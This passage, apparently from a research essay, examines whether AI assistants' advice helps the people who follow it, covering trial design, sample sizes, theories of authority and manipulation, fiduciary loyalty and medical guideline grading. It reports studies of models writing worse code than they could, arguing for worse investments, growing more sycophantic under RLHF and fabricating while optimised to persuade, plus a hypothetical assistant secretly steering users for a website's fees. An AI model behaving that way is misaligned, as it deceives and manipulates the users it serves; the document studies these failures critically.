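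Researchers could test whether training causes people to follow an assistant's advice more without being better off. They could train one copy of a model on immediate ratings and another on later outcomes, then randomly assign people to use the first copy, the second or no assistant. If more people followed the first copy's advice but ended up no better off than people without an assistant, while those using the second were better off, the training signal would be the likely cause.

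## When the gap is evidence of misalignment

Until someone runs an experiment that compares training signals, people have to judge from the gap itself whether an assistant is misaligned. The argument goes like this:

1. An assistant's job is to serve its users.
2. It changes what they do.
3. The change does not serve them.
4. If their benefit were shaping its influence, the change would serve them.
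5. Therefore, something other than their benefit is shaping its influence.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth premise, which is easy to leave out. A devoted friend can talk someone into a pointless apology because the friend has heard only half the story.

Premise 1 depends on what serving someone means. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, asks what an AI should do when a person lacks important information or reasons badly, and suggests that following the person's expressed intentions may not be enough. A user who asks for help wording a message gets what she asked for if the message reads well, whatever reply it receives. The premise is stronger when she asks what she should do, because she presumably wants advice that will turn out well. Premise 2 is false if people only say they followed the advice, or would have done the same thing without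 it. Most other objections are to premise 3 or 4.

### Other explanations for the gap

| Explanation | Premise it attacks | Observation that would support it over misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome measure is too coarse | 3 | Questions about the particular problem show a gain that the general score missed |
| The study is too small | 3 | A larger trial finds a gain |
| The follow-up is too short | 3 | The advised group pulls ahead in later months |
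| The benefit is of another kind | 3 | Knowledge, reassurance or the number of settled decisions improves, on a measure chosen beforehand |
| The comparison group was helped too | 3 | Both groups do better than people who had no conversation |
| Gains and losses cancel | 3, for some users | Some users gain and others lose, and nothing they told the assistant predicts which |
| The problem has no good solution | 4 | Skilled human advisers do no better with the same problems |

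A small study can count against an assistant only if its interval excludes any benefit worth having, so researchers need to decide beforehand what the smallest such benefit is. Luettgau and colleagues did no formal calculation of this kind for the UK trial and based their sample size on similar studies.

When some users gain from the advice and others lose about as much, researchers could test whether the assistant had enough information to tell the two groups apart. They could train a simple statistical model on the transcripts to predict who will lose. If the model predicts this well, the assistant had the information and gave the advice anyway. The model probably would have failed with the Kenyan business owners, because their messages looked alike. In that case, the assistant's mistake was at most failing to ask them for more information.

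The lack of a good solution explains why nobody benefits, but not why more people act. If nothing will mend the friendship, sending the message takes the woman some time and hurts her pride without helping her. An assistant that served her interests would tell her that the message is unlikely to help. So researchers should also check whether the assistant recommends action less often for problems where action rarely works.

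The possibility that people benefited in some other way is the hardest to rule out, because researchers can always test another outcome. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold and the advice affects none of them, they still have a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect". A critic who looks for harm in the same way will probably find some too. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that studies specify what would count as an adverse change, and why, alongside possible benefits.

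Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. He compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time. If researchers decide only afterwards what an assistant should have aimed at, they can call almost any bad result misalignment.

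This is a good objection to drawing strong conclusions from one disappointing trial. It is weaker once a developer has chosen the outcome measure in advance and seen the result. The developer then knows that the advice changes what people do without helping them, and by Großmann's own standard, it is fair to judge later versions of the assistant in light of that knowledge.

### Aims, skill and the limits of advice

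*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what the person likes.

If people really do follow the assistant's advice more without benefiting, there are three possible reasons. The assistant may have the wrong aims, such as winning approval. It may have good aims but lack the skill to work out what would help. Or advice itself may be limited, because a few suggestions after a short conversation may rarely change anyone's life, whoever makes them. Changing what training rewards could correct the aims, and better questions or more knowledge could make up for the lack of skill, but neither would help much if the problem is the limits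 of advice.

Some people use "alignment" more broadly. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a usage in which an AI is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Unskilled advice would then be a form of misalignment. This disagreement is mostly about a word, and a developer who wants to close the gap still has to find out which remedy to use.

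An AI's aims are difficult to identify. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) points out that nobody knows how to define an AI's intent mathematically, and that asking the system about its aims isn't enough because we don't know whether to trust the answer. OpenAI's researchers partly avoided this problem when they tested Codex, an early model for writing programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) counts a model as misaligned if it gives a worse output than the user would prefer, even though it can give the better one and can tell which one the user wants.

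Researchers showed Codex three solved programming problems and then a new one to solve. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Codex could evidently do better, so lack of skill did not explain the result. The researchers considered whether the buggy examples had confused the model, but thought this unlikely because such bugs are common in its training code.

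Researchers could adapt this test to advice by giving a model a user's account of a problem and asking it, in a separate conversation, which of two suggestions would leave the user better off a month later. They would need results from real trials to check its answers. If the model predicts well but recommends the worse suggestion when talking to users, its aims are probably at fault. If it can't predict well however they phrase the question, it lacks skill. If experienced human advisers also can't find a suggestion that helps, the limit is probably in what advice can do.

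The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues comes close to this, because GPT-5 mini could identify the better fund but argued for the worse one when told to. By the Codex standard, it was misaligned with the investor, although it did what its operator wanted.

Some evidence also suggests that a more capable assistant won't automatically give advice that suits the user better. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compares how well models do tasks with how well they work out which task the user wants done. On two sets of tasks, capability explained 43% and 50% of the differences between models in identifying the right task, and something unrelated to capability explained another 39%. Christiano would probably count misunderstanding the user as a lack of skill too, so these results don't separate a model's aims from its skill.

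Trials of mental health apps are evidence against a general limit on how much conversations with an AI can help people. Cachia and colleagues found gains among students who used the Flourish app 3.5 days a week on average, though the study required only two. If there is a limit, it may apply only to brief, one-off advice.

It can be hard to tell whether an assistant has the wrong aims or lacks skill. Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers may invest their own money in the costly products they recommend. These advisers aren't cheating their clients, but their industry profits from such products, and that may have shaped what they believe. Similarly, training on immediate ratings could leave an assistant unable to tell helpful advice from reassuring advice. Its failure on the prediction test would look like a lack of skill, but the cause would be what training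 rewarded.

Christiano warns against assuming that an AI's motives match the objective it was optimised for, since evolution optimised humans for reproduction and most people have other goals. Something other than users' benefit could therefore have shaped the assistant's influence during training, even if the assistant now aims only to benefit users.

### Why a widening gap is stronger evidence

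A gap measured once could come from faulty aims, a lack of skill or a limit of advice. The evidence for faulty aims is stronger if a developer trains a model further and people then follow its advice more, but their benefit stays flat or falls. Both versions face the same kinds of users and problems, and researchers can use the same questionnaire, so none of these can explain the change alone. Further training should also make the model more skilled, if anything. In the Codex experiment, the gap between what models could write and what they did write grew with model size, when it should have shrunk if a lack of skill were the cause.

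Suppose advice from the first version of an assistant raises the share of people who act by 20 percentage points, and each of those people gains 0.2 standard deviations. The average benefit is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. After more training, the advice raises the share by 30 points. If the extra people gain as much as the others, the average should rise to 0.06. If it stays at 0.04, the extra 10 in every 100 people gained nothing. If it falls to 0.02, they lost 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.2 each, assuming nothing changed for the others and the conversation itself has no effect. A fall is better evidence of misalignment than a flat result, because a coarse questionnaire might miss a gain but is unlikely to show it as a loss.

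No one has yet tracked real users' lives across versions in this way, but experiments without users provide related evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that two small models, after being trained only to shift beliefs, used over 25% more misaligned strategies and produced more than four times as many fabrications per game as before.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how to predict the direction of such changes. The researchers sorted prompts by whether a reward model gave higher scores to agreeing with the user's bias or to correcting it. They then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more replies per prompt, sycophancy rose where the reward model favored agreement and fell where it favored correction. A developer could use the same method to make a testable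 prediction about where the gap will widen.

Optimising advice can raise one AI judge's scores more than another's, but it does not always do so. In an experiment in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), one AI judge picked the best of up to 64 replies to each request for advice, and a second judge scored the winners. The second judge's scores improved only 56% as much as the first's, and the two disagreed more as the number of candidates grew. But when the researchers trained a model to give better advice, both judges' scores rose by about 0.4 points, though neither score measured whether the advice helped anyone.

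A developer would also need to test more than two versions. Großmann cites an experiment in which stronger optimisation first improved true performance and then reduced it, so an early comparison would have looked reassuring. In a trial with real people by Kirk and colleagues, users' attachment peaked with moderately warm models, so comparing only the coldest and warmest would have understated the effect of warmth.

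### A check that a developer could run

A developer could measure the gap by withholding direct advice from a random share of consenting users. When any participant asked what to do, the assistant would write a recommendation, but the software would hide it from the group without advice. For that group, the assistant would instead set out the options and ask questions. A month later, the developer would ask all participants how they were doing and which of several actions they had taken, including the recommended one. Because the assistant would have written a recommendation for everyone, the developer could compare how many people in each group took the recommended action, which the UK trial could not do.

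Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a simple rule for the number of people needed in each group:

**n = 16s² / d²**

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the outcome and *d* is the difference to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If researchers measure the outcome in standard deviations, *s* is 1 and the rule becomes n = 16/d².

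Suppose again that advice raises the share of people who follow it by 20 percentage points, and that acting on it improves outcomes by 0.2 standard deviations. The average effect across the group is then 0.04 standard deviations, so the check needs 16 ÷ 0.04² = 10,000 people per group. If acting on the advice improved outcomes by only 0.1, the check would need 40,000 per group, because halving the effect quadruples the sample needed.

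Detecting the rise in following takes far fewer people. For a yes-or-no outcome, *s*² is at most 0.25, so the rule gives at most 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.2² = 100 people per group to detect a rise of 20 percentage points. A trial with a few hundred people can therefore show clearly that an assistant changes what people do but have almost no chance of showing whether it helps them. Many apparent gaps could arise this way even if the advice works.

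Researchers can reduce the required sample by measuring wellbeing before the conversation and adjusting for it. This multiplies the sample size by 1 − r², where *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later scores. With the UK trial's correlation of 0.89, they would need about 2,100 people per group, though a shorter questionnaire would probably give a lower correlation. The groups also don't need to be the same size. Without adjusting for earlier wellbeing, a developer who withheld advice from a tenth of participants would need about 50,000 people with advice but only 5,600 without it.

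Participants would have to know beforehand that the assistant might withhold a recommendation. The developer should exclude emergencies and advice already supported by good evidence, such as seeing a doctor about chest pain. Withholding most everyday advice is easier to defend because nobody knows whether it helps. But participants who don't get a recommendation can ask another assistant. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked AI sites and tracked compliance, but they screened 7,900 people to find suitable participants, and people willing to accept such conditions may not be typical.

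Privacy is harder to protect, because the developer has to link a private conversation to the same person's later answer about their health or marriage. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn that people may disclose more in free text than they agreed to share. They suggest techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. The noise mostly averages out across a large group, but the check would need more people. A developer could also collect only a few ratings and ticked boxes, and store them apart from the transcripts. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them.

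Drop-out could make the result wrong even with a huge sample. Suppose 5% of the advised group are so unhappy with how things went that they never answer, and their wellbeing is 0.8 standard deviations below the group's average. Leaving them out raises the group's measured average by about 0.04 standard deviations, which is as large as the effect the check is meant to detect. To encourage people to return, Luettgau and colleagues paid £18 an hour for the follow-up instead of £12. *Living with AI Companions* used a statistical correction for drop-out, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people leave.

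In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also call for voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. They accept that the answers will be noisy and sensitive, but argue that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect users' lives without anyone checking how.

### The comparison with human advisers

It can seem unfair to hold an assistant to a stricter standard than a human adviser. Few people would ask a friend, mentor or careers coach for results from a randomised trial. If a coach's clients often take her advice and are no happier a month later, we might doubt her skill, but we wouldn't normally suspect her motives. Human advice might also show no benefit in a trial, since the experts recruited by Kumar and colleagues preferred AI replies to popular human comments.

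One reply is that an assistant advises far more people. A coach with 50 clients can do only limited damage with slightly bad advice, and she could never recruit the 10,000 people per group needed to detect that damage. Slightly bad advice from a popular assistant could affect millions of people, and its developer could find enough volunteers within days. People also tend to tell a friend how things turned out, but often don't tell an assistant.

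Another reply is that human advisers make different mistakes, which partly offset one another, while one model may make the same mistake with everyone. Greubel and colleagues found that the chatbot's advice varied less than human advice. However, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote advice about dilemmas before and after talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Their later advice echoed the wording and meaning of the model they had used, but the researchers detected no convergence among people who had used the same one. An assistant could still vary its wording while making the same mistake, such as underestimating how often an apology goes badly.

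Commercial incentives are a weaker reason to treat AI differently. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued conversation even when a user would be better off with less of it. But human advisers can have similar incentives, so any case for testing assistants on these grounds applies to those advisers too. Greubel and colleagues cite a study in which insurance agents who earned commission recommended products that were strictly worse for the customer.

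The comparison shows that a gap alone is poor evidence of bad motives, in people or in AI. But it doesn't excuse developers from checking, since coaches go untested mainly because there is no way to test them like this.

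## Arguments about how much an assistant may influence people

A coach or an AI assistant can give advice without knowing whether it helps. How hard they may push people to follow that advice is partly a moral question, so trials alone can't settle it. Philosophers, economists, doctors and lawyers have answered it differently, and their answers are easiest to compare when applied to a single case.

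A 41-year-old man has worked for a county council for 12 years. The job is dull but secure, with a good pension. A friend has offered him a job at her small company, with less pay but a share of any profits. He explains this to an assistant and asks whether he should leave. The assistant leans towards yes, but nobody has checked whether people who take its advice on such questions end up better off than people who don't.

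Suppose an assistant thinks a man should quit his job. It could keep its view to itself and ask him questions. It could give its view once, with reasons, and admit that nobody has tested its advice. Or it could press him to quit by dwelling on people who regretted staying, raising the subject again the next week and offering to draft his resignation letter.

### Authority that depends on results

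The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His best-known answer is the normal justification thesis, which Himma quotes in full in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. Roughly, someone has authority over you if you would probably do better, at things you already have reason to do, by treating their directives as binding than by deciding for yourself. To have that authority, an assistant would need results showing that people do better by following it, and this one has no such results on career questions.

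Advice gives listeners one more thing to weigh alongside their own reasons, while a directive replaces the weighing. A sailor ordered to drop anchor, for example, doesn't weigh the order against his own opinion of the tide.

The argument for letting someone else's judgment replace your own is that theirs may be right more often. Suppose a man would choose rightly in 60% of similar decisions, and an adviser in 70%. If he always defers, he is right 70% of the time. If he defers in half of their disagreements, picked at random, he is right only 65% of the time. But if the adviser is right only 50% of the time, always deferring lowers his accuracy from 60% to 50%. Without a record of the adviser's past accuracy, he can't tell whether deferring will help.

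The man also wouldn't pick at random. He may know that his friend has already run one company into the ground and has forgotten to mention it to the assistant. By overruling the assistant when he knows something it doesn't, he could do better than either of them alone. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues on related grounds that even a very reliable AI's output should count as one reason among others. He would have people withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

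- The question lies outside the area where someone has validated the AI.
- There are signs of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable adviser disagrees.
- The person has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The job question fits the first situation and probably the last. Lange also warns that people may assume an AI has already taken their own reasons into account.

Results alone might not be enough for Raz either. In his later work, he adds that acting on the right reasons must matter more than deciding for yourself, and many people would say that it doesn't when choosing a career. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises a further condition, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. If that condition holds, the man shouldn't treat the assistant's word as binding even if its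 career advice is excellent, because nobody has found that out yet.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that doing better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for giving them authority. A brilliant careers adviser gives her client a good reason to listen, but she has no right to demand that he resign from his job, and he doesn't wrong her if he stays.

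Few users openly treat an assistant as if it were in charge. In the Claude conversations they studied, Sharma and colleagues found some people asking permission for basic decisions with phrases like "may I", or telling the AI that it knew better than they did. Severe cases of this were much rarer than severe signs of vulnerability, which appeared in about one conversation in 300. But people can obey an assistant without saying so. In experiments by Landes and colleagues, participants kept most of their own opinion, as they would with advice, but responded more to the AI's verdict than to its reasons, which is closer to how people treat an order.

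### Manipulation and selected facts

Many philosophers judge influence more by how it works than by whether it turns out well. On this view, an assistant may offer reasons openly but may not manipulate people, and most of the difficulty is in defining manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several competing accounts.

Faden, Beauchamp and King, writing about medical consent in 1986, treated some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Their example is a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset if he refuses, not because he thinks it is best. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe manipulation as hidden influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Noggle instead defines it by the result the manipulator seeks, which is a faulty belief, an emotion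 that doesn't suit the situation or a misplaced focus of attention. More recently, he has described manipulation as influence that works by getting people to make mistakes.

None of these covers everything. Most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, for example, though they are hardly hidden. But together the definitions rule out much of what a pushy assistant might do to the man. Telling him that only cowards stay would be pressure, and making him dread an old age full of regret would probably give one consideration more weight than it deserves.

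Persuading someone with many true facts is a harder case. It is also more realistic, because having an AI give a lot of information is the best-tested way to make it persuasive. Suppose there are 20 true facts about the man's choice, ten on each side, each of which should double the odds for its side. Someone who heard all 20 would end up at even odds. If the assistant mentions eight facts in favour of leaving and two in favour of staying, the man should end up at 2⁶, or 64 to 1, in favour of leaving, even though everything he heard was true. If he knew that the assistant had picked the facts to persuade him, he would give them almost no weight, since it could have found eight such facts whichever choice was better.

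According to Susser and colleagues, an assistant's selection of facts is a hidden influence if the user could not easily have noticed it, even though every fact is in plain view. On Noggle's earlier account, the selection is also manipulative, because it draws too much of the user's attention to one side. It might not count as manipulation if manipulation meant only pressure.

An assistant has to choose which facts to include, because nobody can list everything, but it can choose the ones that matter most to the user's decision instead of the ones most likely to persuade them. Defenders of nudges also argue that some influence is unavoidable. For example, a surgeon has to describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and each wording steers the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping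 into one another, but this doesn't entitle a passenger to bump a rival candidate out of the door on the way to a job interview. A developer could check how an assistant chooses facts by having the model list the strongest ones on each side in a separate conversation, then seeing which of them it left out when it talked to the user.

The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as negligent influence, where the influencer disregards whether its method shows people good reasons. By this definition, software can manipulate people even if it doesn't intend anything. The definition fits the persuasion experiments in which software picked whichever draft would shift opinion most, because nothing in that procedure checked whether the draft gave anyone a good reason to change their mind.

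Judging influence only by its means misses two major problems. An assistant could reason openly with everyone, without manipulation, and most people could follow its advice yet be no better off. It could also keep arguing after a user had asked it to stop. Most people would consider that too much influence, but it isn't manipulation if the arguments are sound. El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues (2024) partly address the first problem in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They regard rational persuasion as generally unproblematic but accept that it can be wrong when it causes harm.

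Benefiting someone can also excuse manipulating them. Suppose a woman has left an abusive partner in her mind but is tempted to go back on her decision, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to it. Many people would think the friend did the right thing overall, but wish there had been a way to do it without manipulation. This excuse doesn't apply to an assistant with no evidence that its advice helps.

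### Better off by whose judgment

Thaler and Sunstein, whom the economist Robert Sugden quotes, say a nudge should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In the case of the man with the council job, this standard is appealing because it lets him, rather than the assistant or its developer, decide what counts as a good life.

Influence can change the preferences people use to judge it. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example of Sunstein's in which Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one, so she would approve of whichever default the employer picked.

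A career can work the same way. If the man stays, he may come to value security and steady hours. If he leaves, he may come to value independence. His ratings of the two lives, out of ten, might look like this:

| | His rating of staying | His rating of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| After years in the secure job | 7 | 5 |
| After years in the new job | 5 | 7 |

If a researcher asked him afterwards, he would answer 7 either way, so either recommendation would pass. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) outlines Sugden's objection that if preferences depend on the context, we can't use them to choose the context. Sunstein accepts that some cases are hard, and suggests studying people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people choose when they choose actively. Both methods are hard to apply to the job question, because people who leave secure jobs differ from people who stay,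 which makes their later happiness a poor guide to his.

The test works better if he says beforehand what he wants. If his aim is to be home by six to see his daughter, he can check in a year whether the new job allowed it, and the assistant can't make the result look better by changing his tastes. But *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* cites evidence that people construct their preferences as they choose. If he first put his aim into words while talking to an assistant, the assistant may have influenced it.

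Philosophers call a choice transformative if it will change what you care about and you can't know what it will be like until you have made it; a standard example is choosing a career. In *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, Akhlaghi argues that people have a right to find out who they will become by making such choices themselves. In a University of Cambridge article about his work, he considers someone whose new job might not pay for their expensive tastes. An onlooker can't know whether the person will keep those tastes, or whether to put their present or future interests first. He concludes that others may try to prevent a transformative choice only when something outweighs this right, such as the safety of a would-be killer's victims.

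Akhlaghi's argument is about attempts to prevent a choice, so it is most relevant to an assistant that pressed the man to stay. It also matters that the man asked for advice. El-Sayed and colleagues think the argument could affect what advice an assistant may give on such choices, how it presents the advice and whether the user must ask for it first. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald, in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, question whether the right exists.

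### When persuasion is a doctor's duty

Medical ethics gives great weight to patients' autonomy, and many doctors have concluded that they shouldn't try to change a patient's mind. Shaw and Elger (2013), in *Evidence-Based Persuasion*, disagree, and call persuasion an essential part of medicine. In a passage that The Incidental Economist's *Evidence-based persuasion* quotes, they distinguish three kinds:

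| Kind of persuasion | Their verdict | In the job case |
|---|---|---|
| Removing biases | Always mandatory | Correcting his belief that he would lose the pension he has already earned |
| Recommending an action, with evidence and reasons | Usually permissible, sometimes inappropriate | Saying that he should probably leave, and why |
| Creating new biases | Normally impermissible, acceptable in rare cases | Making him feel that staying would be shameful |

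The assistant can give the man reasons, but it lacks the trial evidence a doctor usually has, so the case for recommending is weaker. There is no case for creating a bias, since only a large and well-established benefit could justify that.

An assistant still has a duty to correct biases, but that duty covers less than it seems to. If a man thinks he would lose his pension by leaving his job, the assistant can check the rules. But if it tells him he is staying because he fears change, it is making a claim about his mind that it has no good way to check. He may simply like security. An assistant that treated every reason for staying as a bias could justify any amount of pressure to leave as a correction.

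Doctors, too, can give their opinion when evidence is missing. According to Christine and Kaldjian (2013), shared decision-making requires doctors to be true to their own judgment of the patient's best interest and to acknowledge that the evidence is uncertain. An assistant that followed this model would tell the man that it leans towards him leaving, and that nobody knows whether people who take its career advice do better.

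### What silence costs

In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* announced that ChatGPT would be more reticent about high-stakes personal decisions. If someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and weigh the pros and cons with them. PC Gamer's *OpenAI now says ChatGPT 'shouldn't give you an answer' when asked* pointed out that anyone who wanted to hear "dump him" could still get that advice from Reddit.

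Whether an assistant does less harm by declining to give advice depends on where people go instead. Suppose its advice would leave people an average of 0.1 points worse off on a wellbeing scale. If it declines, half of them ask an online forum, whose advice leaves them 0.3 points worse off, and the other half are unaffected. Declining then leaves people an average of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 points worse off, which is more harm than the assistant's advice would have done. But if the half who seek advice each ask a sister who has changed jobs twice, and her advice leaves them 0.3 points better off, declining leaves people an average of 0.15 points better off. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, experts preferred AI replies over popular Reddit comments, while in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, some of the people who gave up AI for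 two weeks turned to friends and relatives.

Silence can also wrong someone without making him worse off. The man asked a direct question, and an adviser who hides his view isn't being frank with him. The philosopher Marcia Baron, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulativeness as one of two opposite vices. The other is failing to offer "potentially helpful counsel", or to try to stop a drunk guest from driving home.

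Declining to answer also favours one option, the job he already has, because if the conversation leaves him undecided, he will turn up at the council on Monday. Declining is also no better tested than giving advice. BIT's reflective assistant, which only asked questions, did not clearly reduce errors of judgment.

The best reply is that the man loses little by not hearing an untested recommendation. The assistant can still give him the useful part of the answer, the facts and reasons, without saying which choice it favors. Landes and colleagues' results strengthen this reply, because if people respond mainly to the recommendation, a hesitant "probably leave" may influence them more than it should. Researchers could easily test whether an admission of ignorance would correct for that by randomly adding one to some of the assistant's answers and measuring how far people's views move.

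### Loyalty to the user

Now suppose the man is talking to the assistant on a recruitment website that earns a fee whenever someone changes jobs, and the website has secretly instructed it to favour moving. He leaves the council and loves his new job. *AI Agents and the Law (2025)* discusses a similar case, in which a shopping assistant finds what the user wants but has hidden instructions to prefer certain sellers. The shopping assistant has been helpful and done no apparent harm, but it has broken the duty of loyalty that the law imposes on someone who acts for another person.

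Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of AI assistants owe users the fiduciary duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has undertaken to act for another person and exercises judgment over that person's important interests. Lange argues that developers take on this role by designing assistants that seem attentive to users' interests and invite their reliance over weeks or months. A trustee who invests a client's money in a venture from which she will personally profit has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the conflict of interest had already compromised her judgment.

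Lange applies this to what developers measure and optimise. Optimising for signals that track users' benefit creates no conflict of interest. Relying on satisfaction ratings is at first a failure of competence, because they are an imperfect measure of users' interests. It can become disloyal if the developer knows the ratings mislead and does nothing because fixing the problem would reduce engagement. Optimising for retention or revenue is a conflict from the start. The developer must eliminate such a conflict or, if it can't, keep it from shaping decisions that affect users. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. By this standard, a developer would be disloyal if it found in its own data that users followed advice more but were no better off, and kept quiet because they enjoyed the advice, even if the advice hurt nobody.

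The discussion so far has treated the assistant's lack of evidence as fixed, but the developer could gather some. In Lange's view, a fiduciary who could find out about harm and doesn't has breached the duty of care, whether or not there was any harm. Anthropic's sample alone contained nearly 10,000 requests for career advice, so a developer has plenty of people it could ask. The duty extends only to reasonable inquiry, and Lange wants independent reviewers to check any claim that monitoring would cost too much. He concedes that a developer has to watch users more closely to learn more about them, which gives it more power over them.

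Legal scholars have objected to similar proposals for online platforms, partly because the conflicts of interest are built into the business and partly because calling a company a fiduciary might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his account to long-term use of assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation. Loyalty also doesn't determine what an assistant should tell the man. *Who Does Your AI Work For? (2026)* describes a fiduciary assistant as an adviser that respects the user's choices, not a moral authority, and even a perfectly loyal adviser may not know whether he should resign.

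### Where the positions agree and part

Nearly all of these positions would allow the assistant to correct the man's mistake about his pension, ask what he wants from work and tell him that its career advice is untested. Nearly all would forbid it to frighten him, hide the case for staying or bring the subject up every week until he gave in. The exception is the "as judged by themselves" test, which could allow these tactics because he might be glad of the new job after being pushed into it.

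These views differ on whether the assistant should say that it leans towards leaving. Raz's account allows this, as long as the man treats the assistant's view as advice. Christine and Kaldjian's model of a good doctor seems to require it. OpenAI's 2025 approach rules it out, and someone who thinks a person should make a transformative choice unaided would probably agree.

Evidence that the advice helped would divide them further. If a large trial found that people who had this assistant's career advice were clearly better off a year later than people who hadn't, Shaw and Elger would have a much stronger case for recommending. Raz would also have a much stronger case for deferring, provided he thought careers were something to defer about. Susser and colleagues would still object to any hidden selection of facts. Sugden could ask whether the advice had improved people's lives or only changed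 what they wanted from them. If the developer had earned a fee for every resignation, Lange would call the advice disloyal however well those people were doing.

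## Rules that tie the strength of advice to the evidence

Medical guideline panels regularly have to advise doctors before anyone knows how well a treatment works, so they have had to decide how strong their advice may be. Regulators and AI developers have written rules on related questions. None of these rules would have stopped the chatbots in the UK trial from giving advice that people followed without lasting benefit, but some come closer than others.

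### "We recommend" and "we suggest"

More than 110 organisations that write medical guidelines endorse a system called GRADE, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*. A panel using GRADE rates its certainty about a treatment's effects as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment, starts at low. The panel then considers whether to mark the evidence down for bias, imprecision, disagreement between studies, publication bias or indirectness, which means the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.

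Evidence from the UK trial of personal advice would start at high certainty. A panel would probably lower that rating once for indirectness, because the comparison group got advice about hobbies, and again for imprecision, because the results don't rule out a worthwhile benefit to the people who acted on the advice. Certainty about whether the advice helps would then be low.

The panel also compares the treatment's benefits with its harms and burdens, and considers how much patients' preferences differ. If the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and burdens, it makes a strong recommendation ("we recommend"), which implies that all or almost all informed patients would choose the treatment. A weak recommendation ("we suggest") implies that most would, but a substantial number would not. According to *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*,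 doctors should then help each patient reach a choice that reflects their own values. A decision aid does something similar.

GRADE's standard guidance describes adherence as a possible measure of the quality of care only for strong recommendations. A developer who counts how many users take an assistant's advice uses the same measure without a guideline panel's confidence that the advice does good.

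If the benefit is unproven, the panel can normally do no more than suggest. Low certainty can't produce a strong recommendation by itself, though the panel has the power to raise or lower the strength, as *ENGINE*, a paper about writing guidelines, explains. GRADE's guidance describes five situations in which a panel may speak strongly on weak evidence:

- The patient may die, and the treatment might save them.
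- The benefit is doubtful but the harm is certain, so the panel advises against the treatment.
- Two options seem about equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper.
- Two options are certainly about equally good, and one might be riskier or more expensive.
- A treatment might do catastrophic harm, so the panel advises against it.

Only the danger of death justifies pressing people to try something in the hope that it works. The other four are reasons to avoid harm or expense.

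### How often panels break the rule

*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined 202 recommendations in eight national guidelines. Almost three-quarters were strong, and 64% of the strong ones rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. So a little under half of all the recommendations were stronger than the evidence alone would support. The reviewers could match most of these to one of the five situations, but none of the guidelines specified which one applied.

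*Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* found 104 such recommendations in guidelines that used GRADE and judged 91 of them appropriate. In guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine, it judged only 19 of 504 appropriate. The second figure suggests that the five situations don't excuse every such recommendation, even though reviewers who look for an excuse afterwards may be generous.

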